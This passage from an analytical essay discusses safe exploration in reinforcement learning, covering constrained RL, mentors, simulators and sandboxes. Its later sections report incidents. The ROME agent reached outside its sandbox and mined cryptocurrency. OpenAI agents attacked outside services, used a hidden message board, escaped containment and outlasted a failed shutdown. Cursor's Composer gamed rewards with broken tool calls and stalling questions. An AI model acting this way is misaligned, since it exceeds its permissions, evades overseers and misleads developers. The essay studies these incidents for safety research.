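Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm's total regret grows roughly as √K, where K is the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the regret is only about ten times as large, so the average loss per episode falls to a tenth. With high probability, the policy used in every episode also has an expected cost within the limit. Earlier algorithms with similar regret allowed violations to grow as √K too. "Zero violation" refers to expected cost, so a permitted policy can still exceed the limit by chance in a given episode.

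The algorithm first repeats the known policy until it has enough data about it. It then considers every policy whose cost would be within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate, and picks the one with the highest reward on an optimistic estimate. The gap between c₀ and τ is its room for experiment, which shows in the main term of the bound on regret:

H³ / (τ − c₀) · √(S³AK)

H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Halving the gap doubles the bound. Even in a toy world with 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a gap of 1, the bound is 2 million times √K. An agent can't lose more than 10 points per episode there, so the bound is uninformative until about 40 billion episodes. The proof shows that an agent can learn with zero violations, but not that it will learn quickly.

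Liu and colleagues can no longer guarantee zero violations if the agent knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its cost is, but not the policy itself. Their second algorithm instead keeps the total excess over the safety limit below a fixed amount, however long training lasts. But episodes under the limit cancel out episodes over it in this total, so it is a poor measure of injuries.

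### Demonstrations, and why danger can return

People can provide the safe ground by showing the agent what to do. An operator might steer the delivery robot by remote control for a hundred hours. The robot could then learn to copy the operator's driving, including the braking, without hitting anyone. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a single demonstration to train a real robot. Simple geometric rules keep its movements safe, and when the robot stops making progress, it replays parts of the demonstration that worked.

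A robot that only imitates is unlikely to do much better than its teacher, so developers often continue training it with RL. This fine-tuning can make the robot dangerous again. Good demonstrations contain no collisions, and if the operator always kept a metre and a half away from pedestrians, the data don't cover what happens at 30 centimetres. When the reward favours speed, the robot tries smaller gaps, and each one gets slightly more reward until somebody is hurt. Q-learning makes this worse because its value estimates for actions the operator never took are guesses, and the action it picks for having the highest estimate is often one it has overestimated. Once data from the robot's own driving fills the replay buffer, the robot may also lose the caution it copied from the operator.

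There is some evidence that a safe start doesn't keep later training safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on five simulated tasks, starting all of them from the same cautious policy on each task. These policies came from simulators with slightly different physics rather than from imitation, but the fine-tuning step is similar. Two of the methods were standard algorithms of the kind developers normally use for fine-tuning. The new method, SOOPER, stayed within its safety limit throughout training on all five tasks, but at least one of the others did not.

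SOOPER keeps the cautious policy in reserve, like the backup policy in SAILR. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes the action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy acts instead. Suppose the delivery robot is allowed 25 close passes a day and has already had 18. It can take a shortcut if the pessimistic estimate for the rest of the day is 5 more, but not if it is 8.

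The agent also practises inside a learned model. As in SAILR, a handover ends the episode, but the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the cautious policy's expected return from that point instead of a fixed penalty. So it learns to avoid these handovers only when it can do better by itself.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Demonstrations usually come before training, but a teacher can also stay during training and take over whenever the agent needs to explore. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that must become optimal in every possible world ends up destroyed or incapacitated. To avoid this outcome, they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a teacher.

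Mentee has beliefs about how its world works and how its mentor behaves. At each step it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing over to its mentor falls to zero, and that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, measured in bits. If it kept handing over at a steady rate, it would gain infinite information, which is impossible. The second holds because Mentee learns to predict accurately how much reward the mentor's behaviour would bring, so it would detect a consistent shortfall in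 its own reward.

They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps, each of which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7 percent of steps. For the delivery robot, that would be about four minutes in every hour, though somebody would have to be available all the time to take over.

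A mentor has one advantage over a human blocker. Some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated or unfamiliar that a person wouldn't recognise them as dangerous, but would never carry them out either. Cohen and colleagues think blocking is better when people can recognise the danger, because it interferes less with the agent.

Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and enter a trap that it predicts is harmless. The comparison with the mentor doesn't rule this out, since a mentor who took over once Mentee was in the trap would do no better. An earlier agent by Kosoy, which Cohen and colleagues discuss, takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. This rule is stricter, but it is practical only where the same states keep coming up.

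Plaut and colleagues later proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent must either ask its mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. Suppose a mentor always brakes when an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, and the agent knows that this distance is one of 100 values. If the agent asks whenever the remaining values imply different actions, each answer rules out at least one of them, so it needs at most 99 questions and never has to guess. If the mentor's decisions followed no pattern, the agent would have to ask in every new situation.

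*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, also by Plaut and colleagues, extends this to agents that seek high reward in a world where mistakes can be permanent and there are no resets. Their agent applies what it learns from the mentor to similar states. Both its regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the time it spends acting, so it gradually becomes self-sufficient.

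### Tests on a real car

Some of these methods have kept a real machine within its limits while it learned. Wendl and colleagues ran SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that chose an action 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car started with a cautious policy from a simulator. In five training runs, it roughly doubled that policy's reward and stayed within its safety limit throughout.

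In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a similar car and task but started from recordings of real driving. Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples several possible models of the car and accepts a policy only if it is safe in all of them. Over three training runs, it improved on the starting policy and stayed safe. A version that used only the average of its cost estimates had higher costs during training, as one would expect from the grassy bank example.

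The second experiment measured collisions by the energy the car lost when it hit a tyre, and a person had to put the car back after each episode. These experiments tested learning outside a simulator, but with a toy car, a fixed obstacle and no people in the car's path. A handful of training runs also can't show how often a rare accident would happen.

Caution can slow learning too. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses ATACOM, a safety layer that researchers have used to fine-tune a real robot playing air hockey. The layer keeps the robot safe with little computation, but it hampers exploration, especially early in training.

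### The weak points of a safe start

Unsafe policies may separate the best policy from the ones an agent already knows are safe. If a ditch lies between the depot and most of the customers, for example, a delivery robot is safe if it stays away from the ditch or jumps it at full speed, but it falls in if it tries to jump at any lower speed. A robot that raises its speed a little at a time can't learn the full-speed jump without trying dangerous speeds first. Vignola and colleagues therefore guarantee only a policy close to the best one that the agent can reach from its starting point through a continuous series of safe policies. ActSafe's guarantee has the same kind of limit. A demonstration of the full-speed jump would give the robot a second safe policy to start from, but only somebody who already knew how to make the jump could provide it.

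The model may also be wrong. Pessimism protects the agent only if the real world is among the possibilities it considers. Vignola and colleagues' proof assumes that the designers know a limit B on how far the real car can differ from the starting model. It also requires enough sampled models for at least one to be close to the truth. For a state described by 45 numbers, as on the race car, their formula requires more than 27 billion models for 99 percent confidence, even if B is only 1. They report that far fewer are enough in practice. On the car they used a small group of neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover, so the good results are evidence that the method works there but not a mathematical guarantee.

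Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise some earlier methods for assuming that nearby states are about equally safe, and others for relying on an expert who may not be available. Their own agent doesn't need a known safe policy, but it must be able to see which states within a few steps are unsafe. It estimates both the risk of each action and how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose one action has an estimated risk of 2 percent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and another has a risk of 4 percent with a standard deviation of half a point. With 90 percent confidence, the inequality they use puts the risk at no more than three standard deviations above the estimate, which is 11 percent for the first action and 5.5 percent for the second. The second is therefore the more cautious choice, although its estimated risk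 is higher. The method depends on recognising danger from a short distance, which a robot may be able to do for walls but not for a patch of ice.

None of these methods produces its own starting point. A safe first policy is easy to find, since the delivery robot can stay in the depot, but this teaches it nothing about the streets. Suppose its limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident per day. A fully pessimistic robot must plan as if every trip will end in a serious accident, so it can set out on only one day in a thousand, or about once every three years. To go out more often, it needs evidence about the streets that doesn't come from its own driving.

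## Keeping training inside a simulator or sandbox

A fully pessimistic robot needs evidence about the streets that doesn't come from its own driving, and developers usually get it from a simulator. The strongest objection to the whole argument is that if an agent can make all its mistakes in a simulator or sandbox, where they harm nobody, it hardly matters how many it makes or how often it forgets what it learned from them. The fourth premise is that developers cannot keep training wholly inside one.

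Whether they can depends on the setting:

| Setting | Example | How harm can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: a program imitates the world | A simulated delivery robot drives past simulated pedestrians | The finished robot meets a danger that the simulator left out or got wrong |
| Sandbox: real computers, fenced off from other systems | A coding agent edits and runs a copy of a company's software | An action has effects outside the fence |
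| Live service: real users | A coding agent learns from programmers who are using it at work | A mistake affects a user as soon as it happens |

### Robots that learn in simulation

Simulation works well for teaching robots to walk. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a humanoid with PPO by running 4,096 simulated copies of it at once. Split across that many copies, the 100 million steps that would keep one delivery robot on the pavement for almost four months would take each copy about 41 minutes of driving. The researchers then loaded the finished policy onto the real robot, which did no further learning.

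*Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (November 2026) applies the same approach to a harder task. One policy learned to cross several kinds of obstacle in simulation, then ran unchanged on a real humanoid robot, the Noetix E1. The robot completed four of five mixed courses, switching between movements by itself as the obstacles changed. With only five attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. But an untrained policy learning this on a real robot would have fallen a great many times first. According to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), the robotics company Skild AI reports that its S1 plays soccer in the real world after more than 140 years of simulated play against itself.

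The fourth premise is false as it stands for walking and climbing, because developers can do all the RL in a simulator and get a robot that works.

### The gap between simulator and world

Every simulator simplifies the real world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, attributes the difficulty of moving robots from simulation to the real world to these simplifications, and describes closing the gap as one of the most pressing challenges in the field. Sometimes the simulator also supplies information that the real robot lacks. The 4,096 simulated humanoids received their own forward speed as an input, but the real robot had no direct way to measure it, so the researchers set that input to zero and relied on the robot's recent history instead.

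A common remedy is *domain randomisation*. The simulator's physics change from one episode to the next, so the policy has to cope with many slightly different worlds, and the designers hope that the real one resembles some of them. If ξ (xi) stands for one choice of friction, weight, delay and so on, training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise the average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

where J(π, ξ) is the policy's expected return in world ξ. The humanoid researchers, for example, delayed the robot's actions by a random number of time steps to imitate a slow control system.

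Training a robot to do well on average in simulation can teach it to ignore a rare danger. Suppose that 1 percent of the delivery robot's simulated pavements are icy, and that it can't tell ice from rain. Driving slowly enough for ice would reduce its deliveries by 2 percent on all pavements. Ignoring the ice would lose at most 1 percent of deliveries, even if the robot delivered nothing on icy pavements, so the best policy on average is to ignore it. The designers could correct this by adding a separate penalty for falls, but only because they had thought of ice.

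*HuGo* (2026) measured the gap between simulated and real performance on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot's high-level policies were programs written by a language model, so this wasn't a test of RL, but the same physical differences affect any policy developed in a simulator. For each of two tasks, *HuGo* took the three programs with the highest success rates in simulation and ran each 15 times on the robot. The best program succeeded 14 times on one task and 10 times on the other, close to its simulated rate. Some of the others did worse than in simulation, mainly because contact with objects and the robot's response to commands were different. A developer therefore can't safely choose between policies by their simulated scores alone.

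The harm comes after training rather than during it, when the finished robot meets a danger that its simulator left out and is as unprepared for it as an untrained robot. If the developer then continues training on the real machine, as people already do with robot arms that an operator can take over, the original problem of harm during training returns.

### Simulating people

Saunders and colleagues thought that for many tasks nobody could simulate humans accurately. Language models can now play the part of a person in conversation, so researchers can test this claim.

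Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 language models. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated

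similarity = 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

where M is the model's figure and H is the human one. If people showed frustration in 30 percent of conversations and a simulated customer did so in 10 percent, the similarity would be 2 × 10 / 40 × 100 = 50.

They combined such scores with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how the customers rated it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other groups of people, who also differ somewhat from one another. The gap was widest in communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people 87.4. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake instead of objecting as a person would. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that makes agents look more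 successful than they are with people.

The simulated customers were also too generous. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall quality by 18 percent of the scale, so an agent that learned from its ratings would be rewarded for service that real customers disliked. Newer models won't necessarily fix this, because Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models aren't reliably better at imitating customers. The true gap may be larger than they measured, because their participants were playing a role and had no real problem, such as a cancelled flight, to be angry about.

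*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. An agent trained on them might therefore make mistakes more often with real customers from these groups.

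Both studies evaluated agents, and neither shows how well a program can simulate a pedestrian. Streets are also hard to simulate because people change their behaviour in response to the robot. Children may discover that it always stops for them and start jumping in front of it for fun. Recordings of children made before delivery robots existed won't include this behaviour.

### Sandboxes for agents that use computers

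In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that RL has worked so well for coding partly because a computer is much easier to copy than a street. They work at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and Composer is its model.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor builds its sandboxes. Each training attempt runs in its own virtual machine, a computer imitated in software, with a copy of a project's code. The agent can edit files, run commands and search the web. Internet requests pass through a service that enforces rules about what is allowed, and the agent's tool calls go to a separate copy of Cursor's servers. The system can save a machine's whole state, including its memory, and restore it later.

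A sandbox lets a developer reset a coding agent's environment, much as an Atari emulator can reset a game. If the agent deletes a database, the developer can restore it from a saved state. An agent that tries commands at random can therefore do almost no harm, as long as its actions have no effects outside the sandbox.

Sealing the sandbox completely would be safer, but the agent would get no practice at looking things up or downloading software, so developers have often allowed some outside access. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2025), a survey of how developers train such agents, lists safe exploration during RL among the field's open challenges.

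### ROME

*Let It Flow* (December 2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a case in which a sandbox failed during RL training. The paper is mainly about how the team built ROME, a language-model agent that writes code and uses computer tools. During training, each task ran in its own sandbox with restricted network access, which was supposed to contain any damage the agent did.

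Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the team's training servers for attempts to reach computers on the internal network and for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations. The team had seen no sign of this in its training curves. The researchers first suspected an outside attacker or a mistake in their network settings, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs contained the agent's commands that had caused it.

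The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address and had used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. This took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the team to legal trouble. Neither action was part of a task or needed to complete one.

The team responded by adding safety-focused tasks to the training data. These looked ordinary but nudged the agent toward unsafe actions, such as changing protected system files during a coding job, and were paired with examples of doing the job properly. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers also tightened the restrictions on the model.

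ROME is good evidence that an agent can cause real effects outside its sandbox while it is still learning, but weaker evidence about why. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of tool use under RL, but doesn't report how often it happened, what reward those episodes earned, or whether the model did the same before RL. Cryptocurrency mining is very unlikely to have helped the agent finish a coding task. It may have been exploration, since the policy chooses its actions partly at random and the language model's training data would have included text about mining.

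### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its RL training twice in 2026, after two separate incidents. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation, which measures what a model can do and need not change its weights. On 20 September, a model reached the internet without permission during a training run (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Only the September incident is direct evidence of harm, or potential harm, during training.

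| | July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents were doing | a cybersecurity evaluation | a training run, on an information-search task |
| What they reached | Hugging Face and four other services | a public chatbot |
| How OpenAI noticed | it discovered the attack on 20 July | an automatic alert within 15 minutes |
| What it paused | RL training of its latest models intended for release | training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models |
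| When work resumed | after two weeks, except for the largest planned RL run | 1 October |

#### The July attack

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that for months before the attack, the agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, including its largest RL training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

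When OpenAI reviewed its other tests, it found dozens more incidents. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) mentions cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and agents that leaked ChatGPT users' private images to the internet. The Australian breach happened in June, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen any individual patient's records.

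After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic said that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the first pause: the attack, and early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. An incident in an evaluation could stop training because OpenAI trains and tests its models in similar environments. OpenAI spent the two weeks strengthening those environments and testing them against attacks. By 18 August, smaller training runs had resumed, but the largest planned RL run and many projects involving Astra were still on hold.

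The new safeguards included stronger isolation and automatic monitoring of all RL training and evaluation in which sufficiently capable models use tools. If the monitoring finds a probable breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

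#### The September incident

The new monitoring had its first publicly known failure about a month later. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Under the 30-minute rule, the run should have ended about two hours earlier.

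The agent had sent queries to a chatbot while trying to answer a research question, which seems to have done little or no damage. The incident is still serious for anyone who relies on sandboxes, because OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening its own, and a more harmful action could have continued for just as long. OpenAI decided to start a new training run with additional alignment work rather than resume training that model. That would be sensible if training had already reinforced the behaviour, since Shen's experiments suggest that a penalty is better at preventing rule-breaking than at removing it once an agent has learned it.

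OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the second pause. The new conditions include a ban on internet access during the training of these models, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The report doesn't mention whether the largest planned run has begun. OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

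### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor sometimes trains its model on real users by choice. It does most of its training in sandboxes, but Jackson and colleagues write that these can't reproduce the person who gives the agent its instructions and reacts to its work. They consider simulated users promising but inaccurate, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found. So they also train Composer through its live service:

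1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from these sessions.
2. It turns the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

The cycle takes about five hours, so users may use several versions in one day. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor didn't have to leave the sandbox, but these useful though modest improvements were apparently enough reason to do so.

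#### Avoiding bad scores

Live training also taught the model two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. One involved *tool calls*, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw away any training example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by producing invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose that a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure −1. On a task where the model succeeds 20 percent of the time, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training makes honest attempts less probable. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so broken calls become more probable, and training doesn't reverse this because Cursor discarded those examples. On a task where the model succeeds 80 percent of the time, honest attempts earn an average of 0.6 and become more probable.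 The model therefore learns to break its calls only on the hard tasks, where the user most needs help. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as failures.

The other way was to ask questions. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking them. The proportion of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

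Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and each complaint helps the developer correct the reward. This is true of faults that users notice, but by then the users have already lost time, and some faults stay hidden. If the agent's edit introduces a security hole that nobody spots, the edit stays in place and looks like a success.

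Most of this harm was mild and reversible, so live training is easier to defend here than on a road. But it is still the kind of automatic experiment on a population that worried Bird and colleagues.

### Were these only faults of configuration?

One could object that these cases involve badly configured systems, so we can learn little about RL from them. This is a strong objection, because a better set-up would have prevented the harm in every case. OpenAI wrote that the September incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions", and a well-sealed sandbox would have made ROME's mining impossible. Cursor's two problems came from errors in how it calculated reward, and it fixed both.

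A flaw in a sandbox causes harm only when an agent uses it. A DQN trained only to play Pong could have run on the same servers for years without mining anything. The mining required both the flaw and an agent able to use it, and developers can work on either.

Preventing escapes by configuration also requires very high reliability. ROME's training used more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. A developer can expect less than one escape in a million episodes only if the escape rate is below one in a million, and would need about three million episodes without an escape to be 95 percent confident of that from experience alone. Even that record would apply only to the agent that produced it, and training keeps changing the agent. OpenAI's experience suggests that such reliability is hard to achieve in practice, since one round of strengthening left a gap that a model used in September,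 and outside experts found further weaknesses after the next round.

It is less clear how much RL contributed. Shen's small model learned from task reward to break a limit it had been given, so RL can produce such behaviour, but nobody has published a comparable test of the models in these incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to examine the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment gave rise to them. A developer could help measure RL's contribution by putting the same model, before and after RL, into a sealed environment with a harmless decoy outside the permitted area, and counting how often each version tried to reach it.

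The fourth premise is about whether developers can keep the effects of training inside a simulator or sandbox. Configuration faults are one of the main reasons they sometimes fail, and it doesn't much matter for this premise how we divide the blame.

### Reward-seeking and blind exploration

Experience tends to correct the harm that a beginner causes through ignorance, such as a robot driving off a kerb while exploring at random. But a capable agent that seeks reward can learn to cause more harm if the harm is rewarded. Composer's broken tool calls were rewarded, so it made more of them as it gained experience.

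The other incidents are harder to classify. ROME's mining earned no obvious reward and looks more like exploration, though ROME knows far more than a DQN does. The September model was working on its assigned question when it consulted the chatbot, and a better answer would probably have earned more reward. OpenAI first reported that the July agents' goal was to steal a benchmark's solutions. METR later concluded, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that their main goal seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked. On either account, they were pursuing something connected with their score.

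Exploration and reward-seeking are linked, however, because RL can reinforce only what the agent has tried. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of taking a forbidden shortcut on each attempt at a task. In 100,000 attempts, it will take the shortcut about ten times, more or less by accident. If the shortcut earns nothing extra, it stays rare. If it earns more than the other attempts, training makes it more likely, which leads to more such attempts and more reinforcement. The agent then repeats because of the reward what it first did by accident. If the shortcut's probability doubled with every round of training, it would appear in most attempts after 13 rounds.

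A sandbox protects much better against blind exploration than against deliberate action. A barrier that takes ten particular steps to get past will almost always stop an agent that moves at random, just as an agent on the cliff will practically never slip ten times in a row. A capable agent can take those ten steps on purpose. Training that makes the agent more capable can therefore weaken the sandbox's protection, whereas a delivery robot normally becomes less dangerous as it learns to drive. Developers then need to strengthen the sandbox as training proceeds, even if nothing goes wrong early on. OpenAI's rules of August 2026 partly address this by requiring the strictest isolation for work with Astra and with models built for cybersecurity.
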